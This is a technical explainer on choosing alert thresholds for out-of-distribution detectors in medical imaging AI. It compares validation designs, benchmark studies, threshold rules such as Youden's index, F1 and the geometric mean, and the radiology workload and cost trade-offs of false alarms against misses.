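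FMUE caught about 140 of its 145 mistakes on RETOUCH, but it flagged 65% of the images to do so. Peng and colleagues report that FMUE flagged 47.86% of images across all five collections, and that 40.40% of all images were flagged despite a correct diagnosis. The true flag rate may be higher, because the rates they give for the separate collections work out at 57.6% overall.

On 1,000 images, FMUE had an average F1 score of 95.17%, while two ophthalmologists scored 61.93% and 76.72%. The doctors saw only single cross-sections, but in practice they usually examine the full three-dimensional scan. A flag helps only if the person who reviews the image does better on it than the classifier, so the clinic should show that person the full scan.

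### Later uses of the same rule

Newer studies still set thresholds from errors, including errors in outlining organs and lesions. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* uses the ordinary Youden index on MRI scans. Its threshold, 0.52, is the median of the best thresholds from five validation rounds, which makes it less dependent on a few unusual mistakes. This threshold flagged 84.3% of unreliable outlines and 20.4% of reliable ones.

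Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, use the same kind of evidential model as UIOS and report that it flagged 89.5% of low-quality or ambiguous images. They chose it to distinguish uncertainty between two similar diseases from uncertainty caused by a poor image or missing knowledge. If the score did this, mistakes between similar diseases would have low uncertainty and be poor substitutes for outliers. Ordinary mistakes therefore become less useful for setting the threshold as the score gets better at isolating unfamiliarity.

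Instead of using Youden's index, a team can also set a target for the share of mistakes to catch. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* does this for organ outlines in radiotherapy. For each organ, the researchers sorted the validation outlines by uncertainty and chose the threshold that would catch a given share of those needing revision. In the running example, a department that wants to catch 95% of mistakes would need a threshold of 0.36, which would also flag 36% of its correctly classified X-rays. That threshold would still catch only 74% of the unseen disease.

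## Setting the threshold with examples of outliers

A team that has examples of outliers can measure the miss rate as well as the false-alarm rate. It scores a validation set of ordinary images and labelled outliers, counts the false alarms and misses at each threshold, and picks the threshold that best balances them. But the measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of outlier in that set, and other kinds may appear in the clinic.

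In the running chest X-ray example, the mean score is 0 for ordinary X-rays, 1 for X-rays showing the unseen disease and 4 for X-rays of the wrong body part, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the team picks the threshold that minimises the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate on its validation set, that threshold depends on which outliers the team collected.

| Outliers in the validation set | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Unseen disease missed | Wrong body part missed |
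|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part only | 2.00 | 2.3% | 84% | 2.3% |
| Nine in ten wrong body part, the rest unseen disease | 1.90 | 2.9% | 82% | 1.8% |
| Half of each | 1.17 | 12% | 57% | 0.2% |
| Unseen disease only | 0.50 | 31% | 31% | 0.02% |

The detector is the same in all four rows. A team that collected only knee and hand X-rays as outliers would measure both error rates at 2.3% and might well be satisfied. But with the same threshold, it would classify only 57% of X-rays correctly in an equal mix of ordinary X-rays and X-rays with the unseen disease. Including a few examples of the disease would barely help, since the threshold falls only from 2 to 1.90 when they make up a tenth of the outliers.

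More images of the same kind don't help either. With 1,000 knee X-rays, the team would know the miss rate for knee X-rays to within about one percentage point, but they still wouldn't know the miss rate for images showing the disease.

### Where the test outliers come from

Researchers can easily overlook this problem if their test outliers resemble their validation outliers. Cao and colleagues describe three designs. In the same-type design, researchers split one outlier collection in two, for example by setting the threshold on some handwritten digits and testing it on others. Cao and colleagues call this common but overly optimistic. In the no-outlier design, researchers use outliers only for testing, as with the percentile rule. In the different-type design, they set the threshold on some outlier collections and test it on others. Cao and colleagues consider this the realistic choice,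 because developers can gather several kinds of outlier but can't foresee all of them.

OpenMIBOOD, the 2025 benchmark, follows the same-type design. Gutbrod and colleagues split every outlier collection into validation and test parts, then pooled the validation parts of the near outliers to tune detector settings such as the layer weights of MDSEns, but not a threshold. One set of gallbladder operations has 8 videos for validation and 72 for testing. In one of MIDOG's seven sets of near outliers, all the validation images come from a single slide.

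Tuning with the right type of outlier did not make up for a weak score. The tuning images included the two outlier groups that differed from the ordinary images only in tumour type, but MDSEns still had to flag more than 80% of ordinary images to catch them.

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) is a medical example of the different-type design. It treats skin conditions with too few images as outliers, and divides them so that the training, validation and test sets share no outlier conditions. A good result then means that the detector recognises conditions that were not used to tune it.

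### The medical benchmark of 2020

Cao and colleagues applied the different-type design to four types of medical image: frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and slides of lymph node tissue. They tested the three kinds of outlier separately, but had no unseen disease for the tissue slides. For frontal chest X-rays, they divided the outliers as follows.

| Kind of outlier | Available groups | Used to set the threshold | Used in the test |
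|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | Nine collections of photographs, symbols and noise; X-rays of five other body areas | 3 | 11 |
| Wrongly prepared image | Side views, children's X-rays, front-to-back views, front-to-back views taken lying down | 1 | 3 |
| Unseen disease | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung | 1 | 3 |

They repeated each test ten times with newly drawn validation and test sets. Every test set had equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

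Many detectors could identify unrelated and wrongly prepared images among the X-rays and retinal photographs. For unseen chest diseases, no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeats, in either the frontal or the side view.

This failure could have two causes: the scores may not separate the diseases from ordinary X-rays, or a threshold set on one disease may not suit the others. An enlarged heart, for example, changes a large part of the image, while a nodule is a small spot. Cao and colleagues also plotted the images by the features of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. The unseen diseases were thoroughly mixed with the ordinary X-rays, which suggests that the scores were the main problem and that a better threshold would have helped little.

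The retinal tests were probably easier. Cao and colleagues list only one collection of poor-quality retinal photographs and one of photographs showing an unseen disease, glaucoma. The validation and test outliers in each test must therefore have come from the same collection, as in the same-type design. The glaucoma photographs also come from a different source than the ordinary ones, so a detector may have responded to a difference in cameras instead of the disease.

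The best detector on average was a simple classifier that learns to separate ordinary images from the validation outliers, using features the disease classifier has already computed. Cao and colleagues suspect that it did well because they gave it three outlier collections instead of one. In an extra experiment with unrelated images and frontal X-rays, the gap between the four best detectors closed quickly as they added collections. This is evidence for using more varied examples, but only for the easiest kind of outlier. For unseen diseases, they always used a single disease for validation, so the benchmark can't show whether three would have worked better.

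### The same design on everyday images

The different-type design also appears in earlier work on digits, clothing and everyday photographs. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, call their version OD-test. Each test uses three collections of images. With clothing as the ordinary images, for example, they might choose the threshold that best separates clothing from letters, then measure how well it separates clothing from digits. They tested each detector on all 308 suitable combinations and compared the results with 46 conventional tests, in which the validation and test outliers came from the same collection.

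The clearest failure was a network trained directly to tell the ordinary images from the validation outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two collections, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third collection. Detectors with more freedom to fit the validation outliers generally lost more accuracy. A detector that fits only a threshold has little freedom, but the running example shows that the threshold can still be set badly. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but still averaged below 80% accuracy on them.

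Shafaei and colleagues advise developers to validate on the widest possible variety of outliers and to choose a detector that doesn't adapt too closely to them. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) takes the second recommendation further by proposing a detector with no settings to tune on outliers. This detector outperformed existing ones on OD-test and at least matched them on conventional tests, where the others could tune their settings on example outliers.

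Cao and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking of detectors, with a classifier trained on outliers at the top. They attribute the difference to the medical data and tasks, but two differences in method may also matter. Shafaei and colleagues trained a whole network on the images, whereas Cao and colleagues fitted only a simple classifier to existing features, which leaves less room to memorise one collection. Cao and colleagues also used three validation collections for unrelated images instead of one.

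### Testing four ways to choose the examples

Both benchmarks compare detectors, whereas Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, kept the detectors fixed and varied the images used to set the threshold. They used small everyday photographs and images of house numbers, not medical images. Their detectors are meant to flag images that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not those images look unusual. A false alarm in their results is therefore a correctly classified image that the detector flags, and a miss is a misclassified image that it doesn't flag.

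They built 24 detectors by combining three sets of ordinary images, two networks for each set, and four scores. Three of the scores are maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The fourth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and checks whether a new image falls outside them.

Each detector faced nine threats:

- three collections of images from classes the network had not learned
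- three alterations of ordinary images: changed brightness, coarser pixels and blur
- three adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to an image so that the classifier fails

Dang and colleagues used each of nine threats in turn as the target. They set the threshold on ordinary images alone, on ordinary images plus examples of the target, on ordinary images plus examples of the other eight threats, or on all of these together. They always tested on ordinary images and examples of the target held out of the threshold set. With 24 detectors, nine threats and four threshold sets, this made 864 runs.

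The "ordinary images alone" set also contains the classifier's mistakes on those images. It corresponds to the method in the previous section, not to the percentile rule.

### Why F1 can flag everything

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, a common choice. Here precision is the share of flagged images that are mistakes, and recall is the share of mistakes that the detector flags:

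F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In 116 of the 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every image in the test set. They blame the unequal numbers of mistakes and correct answers in the threshold sets. If a share π of the images are mistakes, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Sets with eight or nine threats contain many mistakes, because a classifier misclassifies every image from an unknown class. When there are nine mistakes for every correct answer, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.95, which few real detectors can beat.

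They tried two remedies. One was over-sampling, which repeats images from the smaller group until the two groups are roughly balanced. The other was to replace F1 with the geometric mean,

√(recall × specificity),

where specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags everything has a specificity of 0, so its geometric mean is also 0. The numbers of mistakes and correct answers no longer matter, because recall and specificity are each computed within one group.

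The running example shows the effect, with the unseen disease in place of the mistakes.

| How the team chooses the threshold | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Unseen disease missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, nine outliers per ordinary image | −1.80 | 96% | 0.3% |
| F1, equal numbers after over-sampling | −0.08 | 53% | 14% |
| Geometric mean, any mix | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |

Over-sampling prevents the worst result, but maximising F1 still tends to give a low threshold because F1 doesn't count ordinary images that the detector correctly lets through. Consistent with this, Dang and colleagues found in their experiments that F1 with over-sampling caught more mistakes than the geometric mean but produced more false alarms.

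They also compared the geometric mean with the usual threshold, which lets 95% of correctly classified images through. With all four threshold sets, the geometric mean gave better F1 scores and geometric means on the test images, but the 95% rule gave fewer false alarms. These results don't make the geometric mean the better rule for a hospital, because it gives about the same weight to a percentage point of false alarms as to a percentage point of misses, and it can't keep the manual work within a fixed limit.

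### What knowing the threat is worth

The first research question was whether a team that doesn't know the threat can set as good a threshold as one that does. The study found that it can't. Across the 216 combinations of detector and threat, thresholds set with ordinary images plus images of the target threat worked best. Adding images of the other eight threats removed this advantage. The results were then statistically indistinguishable from those with only the other eight threats, because the target's images were a small part of the set.

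Adding examples of the eight other threats to the ordinary images improved the results when Dang and colleagues chose the threshold by over-sampled F1, but worsened them when they chose it by the geometric mean. They then compared the better version of each method. The threshold chosen by the geometric mean from ordinary images alone had a better geometric mean on the test images than the one chosen by F1 from ordinary images plus other threats (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and the F1 scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). Dang and colleagues therefore recommend using only ordinary images and the geometric mean when the threat is unknown.

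These tests measure how consistently one method ranks above another, not how large the difference is. The 216 combinations also share three sets of ordinary images and six networks, so they aren't independent, and the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

The differences can be large. In one case, the ordinary images are CIFAR-10 photographs, the score is the Mahalanobis distance, and the target is an adversarial attack. The AUROC is 0.848 throughout.

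| Images used to set the threshold | F1 with over-sampling: misses | F1 with over-sampling: false alarms | Geometric mean: misses | Geometric mean: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 2.9% | 45.1% | 9.1% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary images and target | 9.1% | 31.9% | 12.1% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary images and eight other threats | 6.3% | 35.1% | 38.7% | 15.7% |

With the geometric mean, adding the eight other threats quadrupled the miss rate compared with using ordinary images alone. The classifier still recognised some altered photographs that had high scores. These counted as correct answers, so the threshold rose to avoid flagging them. With F1, the threshold also rose, but it stayed below the one set with the target because some of the added mistakes had very low scores and F1 favours catching mistakes. Dang and colleagues picked this case because the threshold sets differed most,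 so the usual effect is smaller.

Their result can be reconciled with the advice to collect varied outliers, because the examples serve different purposes. In the benchmarks of Cao and Shafaei and their colleagues, some detectors use the examples to learn what separates outliers from ordinary images, and variety keeps them from learning the peculiarities of one collection. Dang and colleagues use the examples only to set a threshold on a finished score. Extra variety can't improve that score, but it changes the mix of outliers and therefore the compromise made in setting the threshold. A hospital that buys a finished detector would also use the examples only to set a threshold.

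### Diseases held out of training

The best stand-in for an unseen disease is another disease that the classifier wasn't trained on. If the images come from the same hospital and scanners as the training data, the detector has to recognise the disease itself. Developers can leave a common disease out of training, as Cao and colleagues did, or use conditions too rare to train on, as in the dermatology study. Using rare conditions takes less work because the classifier never covered them and doesn't need to be retrained.

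Using a disease as an example outlier requires removing every image that shows it from the training set, not just its label. An X-ray often shows several conditions, so images of the disease can remain under another label, and the classifier may then treat the disease's signs as ordinary.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tested this approach on everyday photographs. They trained many versions of a classifier (50 for CIFAR-10), each with a random selection of classes left out, and used the missing classes as outliers. They tuned the settings of five detectors, rather than the threshold, for the best AUROC, but their results show how well the missing classes represent other outliers.

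On ImageNet-200, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, they compared the missing classes with the real outliers that the OpenOOD benchmark supplies for tuning. For near outliers, the missing classes worked about as well, with changes in AUROC between −0.4 and +0.6 percentage points. For far outliers, they were worse with all five detectors, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. Part of that gap may come from the same-type design, because OpenOOD takes its tuning images from a collection that also appears in the test. Still, one would expect this pattern, because missing classes resemble near outliers and are less informative about images from an unrelated source.

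A classifier trained without pneumothorax is a different network from the one the hospital will use, so its scores may lie on a different scale. The team can carry over the false-alarm rate instead of the raw threshold. If flagging 8% of ordinary images gives an acceptable miss rate for the held-out disease, the team can set the final detector to flag 8% of the ordinary images in its own calibration set. The miss rate may still change because the final network was trained on one more disease.

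### Other views and simulated faults

Images from another view or scan type are easy to collect, because an archive usually records how staff took each image. They can represent routing mistakes, such as a side-view X-ray sent to software for frontal views. They are poor substitutes for disease, since a change of view alters the whole image. On the brain MRI benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues used scans from a different MRI sequence and an unfamiliar scanner as shifted images, and the ViM detector had an AUROC of 0.988 on them. A threshold that separates such images from ordinary ones can be far too high to flag an image with a small lesion.

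A team can simulate blur, noise or poor exposure in its own images to make as many outliers as it needs. Each altered image differs from its original only in the simulated fault, so any difference in score comes from that fault. This is a good way to check whether the detector reacts to a known technical problem.

But the best threshold depends largely on how strong the simulated fault is. Suppose mild blur raises the mean score to 1 and heavy blur raises it to 4. The best threshold is then 0.5 for mild blur and 2 for heavy blur, and the simulation can't show which is right. A radiologist could help by marking where the blurred images become unsafe to read.

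Pure noise is an even weaker substitute. Mondal and colleagues also tuned detectors on images of random noise and on photographs with small adversarial changes. The choice made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 for nearest-neighbour distance, which has one setting. It mattered more for VRA, a detector that reshapes the features before scoring and has three settings. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the test outliers, VRA's AUROC was 0.72 after tuning on noise and 0.86 after tuning on either adversarial changes or missing classes. The results also depended on the strength of the noise.

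Earlier tests of medical detectors also used simulated faults. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge used brain MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of patients over 50 as ordinary images. Its outliers included artificially corrupted or altered scans as well as unseen conditions. Gutbrod and colleagues report that the detectors' performance varied widely between kinds of anomaly and that none was robust enough for immediate clinical use. A detector's success on one simulated fault is therefore weak evidence that it will detect even other simulated faults.

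### Rejected scans from the archive

Scans that staff rejected show the faults that occur at a hospital, in combinations that a simulation may miss, such as a patient who moved during a badly positioned exposure. Cao and colleagues used real retinal photographs that human graders had labelled as bad. Research teams often discard such images. Gutbrod and colleagues left four groups of stroke scans with much lower quality than the rest out of their brain MRI benchmark, along with several scans on which the software failed to remove the skull, because they wanted to test the effect of disease without other changes. A hospital could keep similar scans as examples of outliers.

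An archive of rejected scans, though, contains only the faults that someone noticed. It probably contains few diseases that are missing from the training data, because staff don't reject a good image for showing a rare disease. Staff may also reject a technically perfect X-ray because it belongs to the wrong patient. The image itself is ordinary, so someone has to check the reason for each rejection before using the scan to set a threshold.

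### Leaving out one kind at a time

None of these sources covers every outlier, but a team with several of them can imitate the different-type design. The team sets the threshold without one kind of outlier, measures the miss rate on that kind, and repeats this for each kind. Images of one disease or one technical fault should be held out together, because splitting them would turn the check back into the same-type design.

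In the running example, this check gives miss rates of 84% for the unseen disease and 0.02% for the wrong body part. The average, 42%, is far from both, so the team should report the two miss rates separately, along with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

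## Weighing the costs of the two errors

Once a team has measured both error rates at a range of thresholds, it must decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. It can cap the false-alarm rate, at 5% for example, and catch as many outliers as possible within that cap, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson formulation. Or it can assign a penalty to each kind of error and minimise the expected total.

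The likelihood ratio of an image x, f_out(x)/f_ord(x), measures how much more common such an image is among outliers than among ordinary images. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that, for either goal, the best detector flags images whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. The goal changes only the cutoff. Nobody knows the true ratio for real images, so detectors use a score instead. The score works equally well if a higher score always means a higher ratio, as in the running example.

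The cap is easier to use because it doesn't require knowing the share of outliers or setting any costs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, note that costs are hard to state when they come in different units, such as minutes of a radiologist's time and harm to a patient. One of their formulations caps both error rates and then minimises the classifier's errors on the ordinary images that pass. Sometimes no threshold can satisfy both caps. In the running example, a department can't keep false alarms at 5% and also catch half of the unseen disease. Choosing a 5% cap also involves a judgement about costs, even if nobody has written them down.

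### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Suppose a share p of incoming images are outliers. Let C_FA be the cost of flagging an ordinary image, and C_miss the extra cost of letting an outlier through instead of catching it. For an image x, flagging has an expected cost of P(ordinary | x) · C_FA, and letting it through has an expected cost of P(outlier | x) · C_miss. The detector should flag the image if the second cost is larger. By Bayes' rule,

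P(outlier | x) / P(ordinary | x) = p · f_out(x) / ((1 − p) · f_ord(x)),

so the rule becomes

flag x if f_out(x)/f_ord(x) > (1 − p) · C_FA / (p · C_miss).

If 1% of images are outliers and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio cutoff for flagging an image is 99/20, or about 5. If only 0.1% are outliers, the cutoff rises to about 50, because flagging an image requires stronger evidence when outliers are rarer.

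### Chow's rule for uncertain cases

The same reasoning applies to ordinary images that are hard to classify. Chow's 1970 rule, as stated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is that a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If a manual check costs a fifth as much as a wrong diagnosis, the classifier should answer only when it gives one class a probability above 80%.

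Franc and colleagues combine the two rules. With r(x) as the expected cost of the classifier's answer if x is an ordinary image, the detector should flag x if

r(x) + C_miss · (p / (1 − p)) · f_out(x)/f_ord(x) > C_FA.

The rule reduces to the outlier rule if the classifier never errs on ordinary images, because r(x) is then zero, and to Chow's rule if there are no outliers, because p is then zero. Otherwise the two terms add up, so an image that is somewhat unusual and somewhat uncertain may be worth flagging even if neither reason would be enough alone.

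Franc and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, requiring each method to accept at least 70% of ordinary samples and at most 20% of outliers. The classifier erred on 15.7% of the ordinary samples it accepted when the score measured only the likelihood ratio, and on 13.3% with the combined score. A score that measured only the classifier's risk couldn't meet both limits. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that methods built for one of these problems may be inadequate for both together.

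A flag on an ordinary image can still be useful, because the classifier may misread that image. The calculations below leave this out and count every such flag as a full false alarm.

### Ten thousand X-rays

Suppose there are 10,000 X-rays, of which 50 show the wrong body part, 50 show an unseen disease and 9,900 are ordinary. Their scores follow the normal distributions from the running example. In the table, the cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and each row gives the ratio at which its threshold is best.

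| Cost ratio | Threshold | False alarms | Wrong body parts caught, of 50 | Unseen disease caught, of 50 | Share of flags that are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.61 | 45 | 46 | 3 | 52% |
| 20 | 2.33 | 99 | 48 | 5 | 35% |
| 59 | 1.645 | 495 | 50 | 13 | 11% |
| 99 | 1.17 | 1,189 | 50 | 22 | 6% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% produces 99 false alarms and about 52 catches. At 5%, there are 495 false alarms and about 63 catches. The lower threshold therefore adds 396 false alarms and about 10 catches, or roughly 39 false alarms for each extra catch. If the department has to choose between these two thresholds, the lower one pays only if a miss is more than 39 times as bad as a false alarm. (At a ratio of exactly 39, a threshold of about 1.95 would be better than either.)

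The 5% threshold produces about eight false alarms per outlier caught. This average understates how many false alarms each additional catch brings, because it includes the 52 outliers that the stricter threshold would also have caught.

The number of false alarms per useful catch also depends on which outliers matter. About eight of the ten extra catches show the unseen disease. If a radiologist would notice a knee X-ray without the detector, only those eight count, and there are about 47 false alarms for each.

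If outliers were ten times rarer, each extra outlier caught would bring about 390 more false alarms. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 35% to 5% at the stricter threshold and from 11% to 1% at the lower one. A detector with the same error rates can therefore be useful in a department with many mislabelled files but a nuisance in one with few.

Franc and colleagues also propose limiting the share of outliers among the images that pass, for cases where p is known. This is a weak requirement when outliers are rare. Here outliers make up 1% of all images. Among the images that pass, they make up 0.48% at the stricter threshold and 0.40% at the lower one.

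### The cost ratio inside Youden's index

A team that picks a threshold by formula is also choosing a cost ratio. The expected cost per image is

p · C_miss · (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) · C_FA · FPR,

where TPR is the share of bad images caught and FPR the share of good images flagged. Minimising it is the same as maximising

[p · C_miss / ((1 − p) · C_FA)] · TPR − FPR.

The retinal model UIOS uses the threshold that maximises 2 × TPR − FPR. The expression in brackets must then equal 2, which gives

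C_miss / C_FA = 2(1 − p)/p.

For UIOS, p is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong. The formula implies that a missed mistake is about 65 times as bad as an unnecessary check if p is 3%, and 18 times as bad if p is 10%. On the photographs with early or ambiguous signs, Wang and colleagues found at least 649 mistakes among 3,716 images, which would imply a ratio of no more than about 9. The ratio falls as the classifier makes more mistakes, even though the harm of a wrong diagnosis stays the same.

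Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that the ordinary index, TPR − FPR, makes the cost of a missed patient relative to a false positive depend on the disease's prevalence, p. The ratio is (1 − p)/p, so one missed patient counts as much as three false positives when 25% of patients have the disease, but only a third as much as one false positive when 75% do. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. He accepts the index for some uses, such as screening for a rare disease when a positive result only sends the person to a doctor, but objects to using it by default.

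A department can ask its clinicians for the ratio directly. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* recommends asking them for the largest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true case, and for sensible upper and lower bounds. If one detected ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, surgeons should operate when the risk exceeds 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. In the detector example, even a range of 20 to 60 from the radiologists would have ruled out most thresholds, leaving those with false-alarm rates between about 1% and 5%.

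### What a false alarm costs

Measurements of the burden of outlier flags are hard to find, but radiology departments have some experience with software that flags disease. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) examined a tool that flags head CT scans for suspected bleeding. Only 2.7% of scans showed a bleed, and 21.1% of the flags were correct. Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read the 4,464 scans with a false flag, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for scans that had neither a flag nor a bleed. The flag may not explain all of this 62-second difference, because radiologists in the same network blamed many false flags on calcium deposits and image artefacts, which can themselves make a scan slower to read.

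Those 62 seconds were added to a reading that would have happened anyway. If nobody would otherwise read the image, a false alarm adds the time of a whole reading, which for a screening mammogram is 30 to 60 seconds according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study of breast centres. The table applies these times to the worked example.

| What each false alarm requires | Time for 495 false alarms | Time per extra catch, at 39 false alarms each |
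|---|---|---|
| Extra time on a head CT that a radiologist reads anyway | 8.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| Full reading of a mammogram | 4 to 8 hours | 19 to 39 minutes |
| Full reading of a head CT | 80 hours | 6 hours |

Spending 20 minutes of a radiologist's time to find one more unusual scan may well be acceptable, but six hours may be too much. A repeat scan is a greater burden, because the patient may have to return and, for an X-ray or CT, receives another dose of radiation. A department can reduce this burden by having someone look at a flagged image before recalling the patient.

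False alarms can also delay other patients. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models a reading queue in which radiologists normally read scans in order of arrival, but read flagged scans first. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) uses a similar model to predict how much time a triage tool saves, based on its error rates, disease prevalence, scan arrival rate, reading time and the number of radiologists working. If a hospital moves scans flagged as outliers to the front of such a queue, each false alarm delays every patient behind it. If it sends them to a separate pile that someone checks once a day, the patients with false alarms wait instead.

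The cost rule counts every false alarm equally, but staff may stop paying attention to alerts after many false ones. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who had access to the head CT tool. Only 12 considered false alerts rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Twenty said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions. Only two trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure whether anyone ignored a correct alert.

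If staff begin to ignore flags, a threshold that flags more images can lead them to catch fewer outliers. Suppose that staff dismiss one in five real flags at the 5% threshold, where 11% of flags are real, but none at the 1% threshold. They then catch 50 outliers at the 5% threshold and 52 at the 1% threshold. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes the same worry about radiology reports. Under one set of American guidelines, nearly half of emergency reports would carry an alert, and critics fear that doctors would overlook the urgent ones.

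Flags may also lead to wrong diagnoses. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a comparison of radiologists' readings with and without a tool for brain bleeds. Radiologists correctly cleared 99.8% of scans without a bleed when working alone and 99.3% when using the tool, a difference of about five more false diagnoses per 1,000 such scans.

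### What a miss costs

If a radiologist reads every image soon after the classifier does, a knee X-ray that the detector misses does very little harm, because its content is obvious. The radiologist may also recognise a disease the classifier was never trained on. This protection weakens if radiologists rely on the software. Four of the 65 radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues said they looked less carefully at a scan after a negative result. Self-reports may understate how often this happens.

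A miss is more serious when the classifier's output sets the reading order, because an X-ray showing a disease absent from the training data goes to the back of the queue if it gets a confident "normal" result. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates departments that run several triage programs at once and warns of delays for patients whose disease the software misses and for those with an urgent condition that no program is designed to find. An evaluation limited to the target diseases can overlook the second group, which an outlier detector should catch.

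Failing to flag an out-of-distribution image does the most harm when nobody reads the images that pass. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews systems that separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Such systems are appealing in screening, where more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* calculated that if radiologists had skipped the 56.7% of examinations that the software tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group without the software. But no radiologist could then have caught a cancer that the software missed, and the overall rate doesn't show how the software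 handled images unlike its training data.

The same detector can therefore need different thresholds for different uses. If a hospital judged a miss to be 10 times as bad as a false alarm while radiologists read every image, and 99 times as bad once they stopped, it would lower the threshold in the example from 2.61 to 1.17. False alarms would rise from 45 to 1,189 per 10,000 images, which would take up some of the time automation was meant to save.

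### When staff can't check every flag

Suppose the department can check only 200 of the 10,000 images. In the running example, a threshold of 2.18 produces about 200 flags, of which 54 are outliers. The 5% threshold produces about 557 flags, of which 63 are outliers, but if staff check the first 200 in order of arrival, they reach only 22 of the outliers. A threshold that would catch more outliers if every flag were checked can therefore catch less than half as many when checking is limited. Staff can avoid this by checking the highest-scoring flags first, but they must then wait until the images have accumulated.

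In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers account for limits on checking when they calculate net benefit, which is the benefit of true positives minus the harm of false positives. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the net benefit of the 5% threshold is 63 catches minus 495 false alarms divided by 50, or about 53 catches. If only 200 flagged images can be checked, in order of arrival, it falls to about 19. The threshold of 2.18 gives 51.

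Near a threshold of 2.18, catching one more out-of-distribution image brings about 27 more false alarms. If the department considers a miss worse than 27 false alarms, it has a reason to pay for more checks than the current limit on staff time allows.

The review team also needs enough capacity for days with more flags than average. With 400 X-rays a day and the same mix of images, the 5% threshold produces an average of 22 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 4. A team that can check only 22 will often fall behind. If it can check 30, the flags will exceed its capacity on only about 3% of days, provided they occur independently. A batch of badly exposed images from one machine would break that assumption.

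### Thresholds for inpatients and outpatients

*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to weigh detections against workload for software that finds diseases on chest X-rays. The researchers estimated the share of disease caught at each threshold from 563 X-rays with expert readings, chosen to include many diseased patients. They then ran the software on 15,786 routine X-rays from one hospital and counted the alerts at each threshold, separately for inpatients and outpatients. They lowered the threshold until catching one more percentage point of disease would add more than one percentage point of alerts. They didn't study outliers, but the method could be adapted to out-of-distribution detectors.

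The table compares the vendor's thresholds with the adjusted ones. The detection rates come from 200 routine X-rays in each patient group.

| Finding and patients | Vendor: disease caught | Vendor: X-rays with an alert | Adjusted: disease caught | Adjusted: X-rays with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung, outpatients | 46.8% | 10.6% | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Fluid around the lung, inpatients | 76.3% | 40.6% | 93.5% | 59.1% |
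| Suspected pneumonia, outpatients | 53.2% | 18.2% | 97.9% | 69.9% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 90.9% | 38.7% | 90.9% | 22.0% |

For nodules in inpatients, a higher threshold removed over 40% of the alerts without losing a detection, but only 11 patients in the sample had nodules. The other changes added many alerts. Rudolph and colleagues describe their thresholds as the most sensitive that could still be justified. A department could choose a threshold in between.

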